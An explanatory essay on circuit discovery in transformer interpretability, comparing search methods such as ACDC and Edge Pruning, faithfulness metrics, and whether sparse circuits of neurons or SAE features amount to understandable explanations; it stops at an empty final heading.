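# Whether a Sparse Circuit Is an Understandable Explanation

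## What a circuit search returns, and three properties of the result

Circuit discovery explains what a neural network does by finding the small part of it that produces a chosen behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and a search algorithm removes as much of the network as it can while preserving the behaviour. The result is a diagram of dozens or hundreds of connected parts. The number of parts doesn't show what each part does or how they work together, although researchers often treat a smaller diagram as a better explanation.

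### The model as a graph

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the kind used in current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer uses the total so far to compute the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), then adds them to the total. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

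Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. At the word "to", a head can pick up what the stream holds at "Mary" and add a transformed copy of it. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to the result.

A model can be treated as a graph because the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component, and a researcher can change one term while leaving the others alone. Each term is an edge, a connection through which one node's output affects another node. The researcher chooses whether the nodes are whole layers, heads, single neurons or something finer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, mostly uses heads and whole MLP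 layers. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour.

One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this to 26 heads acting at particular token positions, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. By their account, the heads together find the names, drop any name that has occurred twice, and output the one that remains.

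### Testing a circuit by ablation

A subgraph is only a proposed circuit until someone checks that it can perform the task alone. To check this by ablation, the researcher runs the whole network but overwrites the output of every node outside the circuit, so that those nodes no longer carry information about the input.

The choice of replacement value matters. Zero is the simplest, but later nodes may depend on an earlier node's usual output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used each node's average output over a set of reference sentences, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. The reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but used three unrelated names, where the originals used two names and repeated one. If they had averaged over the original sentences, every ablated node would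 still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, giving the circuit part of the answer. A third option, resampling, inserts the node's value from some other prompt, which guarantees a value that the network actually produces.

With the rest ablated, the researcher measures how much of the behaviour is left. For the sentence above the usual measure *m* is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Write *m(M)* for its value in the full model, *m(C)* for its value when only the circuit runs normally, and *m(∅)* for its value with everything ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and the *MIB* benchmark define faithfulness as

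(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0, the fully ablated model by 0.5 and the circuit by 3.3. Faithfulness is then 2.8 / 3.5, or 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the preference that ablation removed. A circuit with a score of 1 has the same average preference as the model. Scores can exceed 1 because some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the preference for the right name, and a circuit without them can prefer that name more strongly than the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish between doing the task well and doing what the model does, both of which researchers had called faithfulness. A circuit that explains the model needs to do what the model does, including making the same mistakes.

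Wang and colleagues use a simpler score with no baseline. The full model's average logit difference is 3.56 and their circuit's is 0.46 lower, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

### What a node stands for

Many neurons and heads seem to have several unrelated jobs. Researchers call these nodes polysemantic. The most famous example, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a node is awkward in a circuit because any single label for it is wrong part of the time. The label "cat face" is accurate when the image shows a cat and false when it shows a car, but the diagram shows the same box in both cases.

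The standard explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features (properties of the input that the network keeps track of) than they have neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so five features must interfere. When they are spread evenly around a circle, they are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at full strength shows up at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two. The network's output function sets negative values to zero, and a small negative constant added beforehand removes the 0.31 as well. This works while one feature is active at a time. If two features with a common neighbour are active together, the neighbour receives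 0.62, and the constant is too small to cancel it. Overlap therefore helps only when features are rarely active, as the experiments showed. When features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.

Researchers now dispute whether the neurons of large models work this way. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that first illustrated the idea, but Cammarata now thinks the idea is the wrong explanation for that image model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects such compression only in the residual stream.

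If features do overlap, a researcher who wants nodes with one meaning each has to pull them apart. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a few active items from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here each *v* is a fixed direction, each *f* is how strongly that item is active (zero for most items), *b* is a constant, and *ε(x)* is the part of the original that the sum misses. The items are again called features, in the hope that each matches one property of the input. Marks and colleagues, working on the small model Pythia-70M, used dictionaries with 64 times as many items as the vector had dimensions, and *ε* still held between 1% and 15% of the variance. They added these errors to the graph as separate nodes, which keeps the computation exact but leaves nodes that nobody can describe. When they removed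 the residual stream's error nodes, the model's performance collapsed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found circuits of plain neurons that were about as small and as faithful as circuits of features.

### Sparsity, readable nodes and an intelligible algorithm

An ordinary computer program shows how far apart size and clarity can be. This one has five lines:

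```
def f(a, b, c):
    t = [0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4]
    a -= b < 3
    q = a + a//4 - a//100 + a//400
    return (q + t[b-1] + c) % 7
```

The code takes a year, a month and a day and returns the day of the week, with 0 for Sunday. For 1 January 2000 it correctly returns 6, a Saturday, but few people could say why. The third line subtracts one from the year in January and February because any leap day that year has not come yet, and the twelve numbers in the table include a correction for this.

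A fifty-line program could instead count the days since a known Sunday and take the remainder after division by seven, using functions called `is_leap_year` and `days_in_month`. It would be ten times as long as the short program, but anyone could work through it by hand. Renaming *a*, *b* and *c* in the short program to *year*, *month* and *day* would help, but the table and the subtraction would be as puzzling as before, because good names don't give the reader a procedure they can state.

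Sparsity, meaning how few nodes or edges a circuit keeps, is the counterpart of the number of lines. It is measured by counting, so the result depends on the unit. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts connections and lists it as 963 edges. Other conventions combine nodes and edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) sets out a weighted edge count in which a node counts as much as all its outgoing edges, and a single neuron counts as a small fraction of that.

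Even "as small as possible" can mean either that a circuit has the fewest nodes or that no node can be removed without breaking it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes, whose outputs it combines by XOR (written ⊕, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree). The nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂, so the network's output is x₂. The first node alone gives the right output on every input. The second and fourth together do too, since x₁⊕(x₁⊕x₂) is also x₂, but neither works without the other. A search that stops when it can remove nothing more might return either circuit. Both match the network on every input, but they explain its output differently, since the first copies x₂ while the second brings in x₁ and cancels it.

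A readable node has a short description that correctly predicts when it is active and what it does. The evidence has to be a prediction that could have failed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone can use a neuron's description to pick out the texts that activate it (detection), predict its activity (simulation) and compose new inputs that activate it (input synthesis). Wang and colleagues tested the claim that the heads that output the name in GPT-2 small work by copying. The input name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Marks and colleagues hired crowdworkers, who found features easier to interpret than neurons, but ratings are weaker evidence because a person can find a pattern easy to name and name it wrongly.

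Both halves of the definition matter, because what activates a node can look very different from what the node contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it.

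An intelligible algorithm is a procedure, in words or pseudocode, from which a person can predict the behaviour on new inputs. Labelling every node does not provide one, just as good variable names do not explain the table in the short program. The strongest evidence for a procedure comes from inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, especially inputs on which the procedure should fail. If GPT-2 small drops any name that occurs twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors, because the procedure then has no name left to output. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good support for the procedure, but the researchers point out that someone could have thought of these inputs without finding a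 circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on the altered sentences. The three steps predict errors, but they do not explain why the model still gets most of these sentences right.

Faithfulness is separate from all of these. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They found a circuit of 86 nodes, labelled its features and described the algorithm as two pathways that carry the subject's number to the verb. The circuit is small, mostly readable and comes with a stated procedure, but its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it recovers about a fifth of the behaviour.

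A high score can also be unreliable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method often change the score significantly. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods and found that, in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness metric agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. Their measure of agreement also relies on ablation, so the finding shows that two ablation-based measures conflict, not that the faithfulness score is wrong. It is still a reason not to choose a circuit by one number. Even perfect agreement in output would not show that a circuit correctly describes the model's steps. The fifty-line program gives the same weekday as the five-line one for every date, but it is a wrong description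 of the steps the five-line program takes.

### The case for small circuits

According to Hadad and colleagues, who cite seven papers in support, researchers commonly regard smaller circuits as more interpretable. A recent example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained so that nearly all their weights are exactly zero. Its first piece of evidence that this training improves interpretability is that the circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

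There are two arguments for this convention. The first is that a smaller circuit leaves less to understand. Somebody has to look at every node and work out what it does, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of nodes. A graph with *n* nodes and no loops can have up to *n(n−1)/2* edges, so halving the nodes removes about three quarters of the possible edges. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for their 86-node circuit to keep the labelling manageable. The second argument is that whatever the search removed did not matter, because the behaviour survived without it. If both claims hold, a person who understands the small graph understands the behaviour and does not need to explain the rest of the network.

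An experiment on GPT-2 small itself cast doubt on the claim about the removed parts. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally output the name and expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over. They also describe a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and produces the answer if either circuit does. Each circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that contained only one would leave out half of the mechanism.

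They therefore also asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when the same nodes are removed from both. Their own circuit passed when they removed nodes at random or a whole class of heads at a time. It failed when they searched for the worst set to remove, with gaps of up to 3.09 against an original logit difference of 3.56. They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit scores better on size and faithfulness, but it omits the backup heads that keep the model working when the main ones fail.

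## How the search makes a graph small, and what the edge count leaves out

Wang and colleagues compared their two circuits by hand. An automatic search makes comparisons of that kind thousands of times, and it uses only two quantities: how far a circuit's output is from the model's, and how many edges or nodes the circuit has. Most methods minimise some version of

error(C) + λ · size(C)

where *C* is a candidate circuit and λ (lambda) is the price of one more edge. If λ is zero, nothing beats the full model, whose error is also zero. At a higher λ, an edge stays only if removing it would add more than λ to the error.

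### Removing edges one at a time

The researcher makes several choices before the search begins. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses the greater-than task as an example, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. To study this, a researcher collects many such prompts and pairs each with a corrupted prompt that lacks the property of interest. In this task, the corrupted prompt has a start year ending in 01, so low numbers are also valid continuations.

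The researcher also picks a metric. For this task, it can be the probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. KL divergence is more general. It compares all of the circuit's next-token probabilities with the model's and is zero when they match. If the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit splits its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John", the divergence is 0.69. Finally, the researcher decides what counts as a node.

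Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes each incoming edge in turn, replaces its value with the one from the corrupted prompt, and measures the divergence again. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ (tau), ACDC permanently deletes the edge. For example, if the divergence is 0.20 and τ is 0.05, ACDC deletes an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.23 but keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.27.

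Deleting an edge lowers the objective above by λ and raises it by the increase in error. If τ equals λ, deleting an edge only when the error rises by less than τ therefore lowers the objective with every deletion. The search is greedy, so it never revisits a deletion after later ones have changed the graph.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand, which is good evidence that the search finds relevant edges. But the number it keeps depends heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also studied a four-layer model with 1,377 edges that fills in the documentation of Python functions. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. Each deletion at the higher threshold seemed to change the output little, yet the final divergence was 1.2, and on average the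 34-edge circuit scored a wrong variable name above the right one, while the full model scores the right one higher. The count also depends on the ablation. With the threshold held at 0.067 and logit difference as the metric, the search kept 98 edges when it inserted values from corrupted prompts and 177 when it inserted zeros.

### Learning all the masks together

ACDC has to test every edge separately. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusts all the edges at once. Each edge from node *j* to node *i* gets a mask *z* between 0 and 1, and node *i* receives

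z · (value on the original prompt) + (1 − z) · (value on the corrupted prompt)

Gradient descent adjusts the masks and leaves the model's weights fixed. It minimizes the KL divergence plus a second term that pushes the masks towards zero. The researcher sets a target for the share of edges to remove, and the method adjusts the strength of the second term during training to reach it. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

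Because the masks change together, Edge Pruning can account for edges that matter only in combination. This helped most on harder datasets. For the name task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning removed 98.8% of the edges and matched the faithfulness that ACDC, the next-best method, reached at 96.8%. Its circuit therefore had 2.65 times fewer edges. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, while ACDC took more than five hours.

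### What changed in 2025 and 2026

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the usual procedure now is to score every component and then select a subset. The scores normally come from gradients. To estimate the effect of giving an edge its corrupted value, the method multiplies the difference between the edge's original and corrupted values by the slope of the metric at the original value. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all the edges for a prompt. This is an approximation because the slope can change between the two values, so a common variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between them. Arora and colleagues replaced the gradient with a different backward calculation, RelP, and got the best results on three of five benchmark tasks.

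Evaluation has changed as well. Mueller and colleagues did not want the choice of threshold to decide which method looks best, so the *MIB* benchmark measures faithfulness *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of its two scores is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where *C_k* is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges, and lower is better. This removes one arbitrary choice, but it rewards good circuits at every size equally. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, the only ones that a person could hope to read through, cover one hundredth of the integral's range.

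Other methods changed the objective. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses no corrupted prompts. It mixes random noise into each component and penalises the circuit for the information it still takes from the model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts masks on whole layers, heads and single neurons in the same run. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ablates nothing during the search. It predicts each SAE feature's activity from earlier features by linear regression, and a penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. This takes little enough compute to work on large dictionaries, but the resulting edges are statistical dependencies, and the researchers do not claim to recover each edge's causal effect. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from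 Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) looks for the fewest nodes that keep performance above a set level.

| Method | Error | Penalty or limit on size | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | KL divergence or a task metric | Threshold τ for each edge | Heads and MLP layers |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | KL divergence | Target share of edges to remove | Heads and MLP layers |
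| Bian and colleagues | KL divergence | β × information kept from the model | Heads and MLP layers |
| Haider and colleagues | KL divergence and a margin for the right answer | λ × expected number of active nodes | Layers, heads and neurons |
| Yin and colleagues | Squared error in predicted activity | λ × sum of absolute weights | Neurons or SAE features |
| Uddin and colleagues | Minimum share of accuracy to keep | Number of nodes | Learned features |

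### Nothing in the objective makes a node readable

None of these objectives contains a term for whether anyone can describe a node. Two circuits with the same error and size get the same score, even if every node in one has a tested label and nobody can explain any node in the other.

The penalty can favour nodes that perform several operations. Suppose the penalty per edge, λ, is 0.01 and a task needs two operations. One circuit uses a separate head for each, with six edges and an error of 0.10, for a total of 0.16. Another uses a single head for both, with four edges and an error of 0.11, for a total of 0.15. The search returns the second circuit, although the first is slightly more accurate and would be easier to label.

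Yin and colleagues get more readable graphs because they use SAE features as nodes, a choice they make before the regression starts. The penalty is the same whether a connection leads to a feature that someone can name or to one that nobody can. A researcher could add a third term that penalizes nodes without a working description, but would then need to describe and test every candidate node before the search. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and a feature dictionary can be much larger.

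An experiment on GPT-2 small shows that simpler representations do not reliably lead to fewer edges either. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained one copy of the model further on ordinary inputs and another on inputs with small disturbances chosen to cause errors. Both versions still solved more than 99% of the name task. In the version trained with disturbances, 26% fewer SAE features were active at the important positions, and an SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better. The table shows how many edges each version needed to reach a given faithfulness.

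| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with simpler representations has the larger graph at 70%, an equal one at 85% and a much smaller one at 95%. Elimadi does not consider anything below 85% a circuit, and by that standard the simpler model never needs more edges here. The sizes are rough, since the experiment tried only certain edge counts. Having fewer active features also does not mean that anyone can name them. Still, the name circuit in the first column ranges from under 2% of the model's 32,491 edges to about half of them, depending on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce, which makes it hard to say how big the circuit is.

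### One edge or nine million

The edge count also depends on what the researcher calls a node. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If the layer is one node, a connection from a head to that layer is one edge. If each neuron is a node, the same connection becomes 3,072 edges, since each neuron applies its own weights to the head's output. A connection from one MLP layer to a later one becomes 9,437,184 edges (3,072 × 3,072).

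The circuit found by hand for the greater-than task includes the last four MLP layers and the six edges between them. If the graph is redrawn with individual neurons as nodes instead of whole layers, those six edges become 56,623,104, although the weights and outputs stay the same.

The edge count of the whole model depends just as much on how nodes and edges are defined. Elimadi's total of 32,491 treats heads and MLP layers as nodes and counts separate edges into each head's query, key and value inputs, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. Merging those three inputs leaves 11,611 edges. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons instead gives about 633 million. Conmy and colleagues list 32,923 edges for the same model. The extra 432 edges amount to three for each of the 144 heads, which is what counting the links from a head's own inputs to its output would add.

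A coarse node, such as a whole MLP layer, can contain many neurons that the task doesn't need. Haider and colleagues examined an Edge Pruning circuit for the greater-than task that had lost 98.75% of its edges but still contained all 12 MLP layers, and so all 36,864 neurons. Their own method kept 3,366 neurons in six layers, and the smaller circuit chose correctly 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the Edge Pruning circuit. The edge count had made the Edge Pruning circuit look almost minimal, although more than nine tenths of its neurons could be removed. Even the smaller circuit is hard to understand neuron by neuron, because its last four layers keep 382, 481, 619 and 420 neurons, which allows about 1.34 million connections between them.

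Merging nodes, by contrast, lowers the edge count by moving computation inside a node. A researcher could draw the whole model as one node with an input and an output. That graph would have two edges and perfect faithfulness, but it would explain nothing. A less obvious case comes from the Python documentation task, where researchers working by hand had found a head that does different things at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save computing time, and they point out that nobody could infer the two functions from ACDC's graph. Uddin and colleagues also merge nodes, but only to speed up the search, and then split the promising groups to choose individual features.

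A weighted edge count, like the one in the BlackboxNLP shared task, makes circuits with different kinds of nodes easier to compare, but it gives no information about what happens inside a node.

Researchers sometimes count the edges of one graph but test a larger one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They scored each circuit in two ways. One test kept only the edges ACDC had selected. The other, which they describe as the more common practice, kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, because the circuit was using connections left out of its edge count.

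A circuit can also have more edges without having a more complicated mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched separately with common and rare tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. Yet edges found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits differed mostly in which dispensable edges the search happened to keep. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a node, so their result applies only to connections between whole heads and layers.

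### What a low count establishes

If a circuit with few edges passes a proper edge-level test, then on this dataset everything outside the circuit can take its corrupted values at the same time without changing the metric much. This strongly restricts where the relevant computation can be.

The corrupted prompts limit what this circuit can explain. In the greater-than task, both prompts in a pair are about a war and stop after the first two digits of a year. Any component that detects only those shared features has the same output on both prompts, so replacing its output changes nothing and the search can discard it. The 68 edges help explain why the model prefers numbers above 17, but they need not include whatever makes it produce a two-digit number at all. Mueller and colleagues give a similar example for the name task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit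 is for choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing a name at all.

Components outside the circuit may also affect the behaviour. When ACDC used logit difference as its metric, it never found the heads that lower the score of the correct name. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that the original study had not identified.

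Researchers can also test a circuit by ablating it and keeping the model's other edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) does this for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. Circuits with 5,000 of a Llama model's 386,713 edges scored around 0.6 for faithfulness, while the remaining edges scored close to random. This suggests that the circuits contain something necessary for the model's answers. But the edges left after removing circuits found by worse search methods scored just as badly, so the test does little to show which circuit is better.

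A circuit can be useful before anyone has worked out what its nodes do. In the Python documentation task, ACDC included a head that was missing from the main hand-made circuit and showed how it connects to the others. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to test whether CodeLlama-13B evaluates logical expressions the same way when it gets instructions as when it gets worked examples. The circuits for the two kinds of prompt had 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3.87 million edges, and shared 653. Each circuit still got about three quarters of the answers right when tested with the other kind of prompt. This cross-test is better evidence of a common mechanism than the shared edges are, because circuits can differ a lot and still compute the same thing.

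Researchers who build these methods seldom claim more than this. Conmy and colleagues divide the work into choosing a behaviour, choosing the nodes and removing connections, and automate only the removal. Working out what each component does comes afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of their CodeLlama circuit and say that interpreting the whole circuit remains difficult.

Some papers make stronger claims, often in passing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, says that ACDC removes connections until a "clean, logical, and interpretable circuit remains". Yin and colleagues write that sparsity leads to more interpretable circuits. Uddin and colleagues treat the number of nodes as the measure of interpretability, although they are unsure whether anyone can interpret their circuits with more than several hundred nodes. Even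 Conmy and colleagues suggest in their impact statement that ACDC could help by removing "uninterpretable and insignificant components", although its threshold tests only for significance.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". After pruning, three tasks whose circuits looked simple were chosen, and finding out what each circuit did took about a day of work.

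## Nodes that can and cannot be named

A researcher who wants labelled nodes has to decide what the nodes are before the search starts. For several years the usual choice was SAE features. One of the main arguments for them came from Marks and colleagues, who searched Pythia-70M for circuits with features as nodes and then with neurons. The feature circuits were far smaller, and people found their nodes easier to describe. Researchers have since found neuron circuits that are just as small, so the main remaining reason to prefer features is that they are easier to describe. Several groups disputed that too in the autumn of 2026.

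### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, from "The parents", which needs "are", to "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does". They paired each sentence with one whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb form and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold. Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes also destroyed the behaviour, whereas it took removing hundreds of neurons to do the same.

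The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. A feature circuit can include error nodes, and Marks and colleagues say that such a node, which covers a whole vector of activations, can't fairly be counted as one neuron. The average also obscures a hard case, the 86-node graph for agreement across a relative clause, which has a faithfulness of only 0.21. A person can read that graph partly because it leaves out most of the behaviour.

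To find out whether the nodes were readable, the researchers asked people to rate them from 0 to 100. Each rater saw the tokens on which a node was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the node was ablated, and some passages with the active tokens shaded. The rater then wrote a description and gave a score. These are the averages:

| Nodes rated | Neurons | SAE features |
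|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 with the largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 with the largest effect on a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features that matter for a task scored higher than random features, but important neurons scored about the same as random ones. The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They also noticed that raters tended to label a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical properties such as "plural nouns". In a circuit for verb agreement, the grammatical property matters, not the topic. A rater who sees a plural-noun feature activate in several political articles might label it "politics" and give it a high score, even though the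 label is wrong for the circuit.

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues tested feature labels by using them to choose which features to ablate. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. After the ablation, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

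The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons, because they couldn't tell what the neurons did. One was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They instead used balanced data, which the person inspecting the features did not have, to find the neurons that raised gender predictions. Even with this advantage, accuracy on the profession reached only 75.5%. The experiment is better evidence for the feature labels than the ratings are, since a wrong label could have made the classifier worse. But the labels only had to be good enough to sort features into "about gender" or "not about gender".

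### Working back from the predicted word

An attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2 small used a harder test, in which labelled features had to explain single predictions well enough for the explanation to be written as pseudocode. The replication built a graph for each of five prompts and started from the most influential feature at the end of the graph, which it labelled by the tokens that feature made more likely on that prompt. Everything earlier in the graph acts through the last nodes, so if those don't explain the predicted word, the earlier ones can't either.

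| Prompt | Model's first choice | Most influential last feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | The word "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Code |

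The paper counts two matches, the closing parenthesis and "question". This count is strict, since a feature for the surnames of people named Michael also narrows down the answer. The nodes further back are a bigger problem. The paper lists the three strongest inputs to each of the two matching features, and in each list it labels two inputs "unclear meaning" and the other "casual exclamations". The exclamations node and one of the unclear nodes appear in both lists. Because these two nodes feed both the closing parenthesis and "question", they can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

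Five prompts is a small sample, and a graph for one prompt contains influences that would average out over the hundreds of similar sentences Marks and colleagues used. Some labels did hold up, since ablating a chain of features with a clear meaning changed the model's predictions in a sensible way. The authors also warned that such a graph can look more readable than it is, because a reader can often scan it and pick out one informative node. They blamed dictionaries trained on one layer at a time and expected attribution graphs that span layers to do better.

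### Where to measure a neuron

The figure of 1,500 neurons depends on an unusual use of the word. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any single coordinate of the model's activation vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it. For an MLP, they used the coordinates of its output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, before the matrix known as the down projection turns them into that output:

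output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each *h* is the activation of one hidden unit, and each *w* is the fixed vector that unit adds to the output. Suppose only the first unit is active, with h₁ = 2 and w₁ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output is (1, −1, 1, 1). A circuit made of hidden units needs one node to represent this output, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues used, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single hidden unit can affect all of them.

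Hidden units are also a less arbitrary choice. A nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a researcher can't mix them without changing what the network computes. But a researcher could, in principle, rotate all the output coordinates and adjust the matrices that read them to compensate. The model would behave identically, but its "neurons" would all be different. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

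Features still had a small lead, but it disappeared when the researchers scored nodes with RelP, the attribution method that did well on the *MIB* benchmark. RelP replaces each nonlinear function with a linear one that gives the same value on the given input. Llama's nonlinearity multiplies *x* by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying *x* by the slope gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP treats 0.88 as a constant and gets exactly 1.76. About 200 neurons chosen by their RelP scores were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model, so the linear replacements affected only the choice of nodes. Results from two Gemma 2 models gave further support.

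Llama is over a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M, so these results don't show what a search of Pythia's hidden units would have found. They do show that neuron circuits aren't always too large to study. It is also unclear how the ratings apply to hidden units, because many of the "neurons" that scored about 30 out of 100 were coordinates of some other vector. Two circuits of 200 nodes can be equally faithful even if every node in one has a good description and no node in the other does.

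### The Texas circuit

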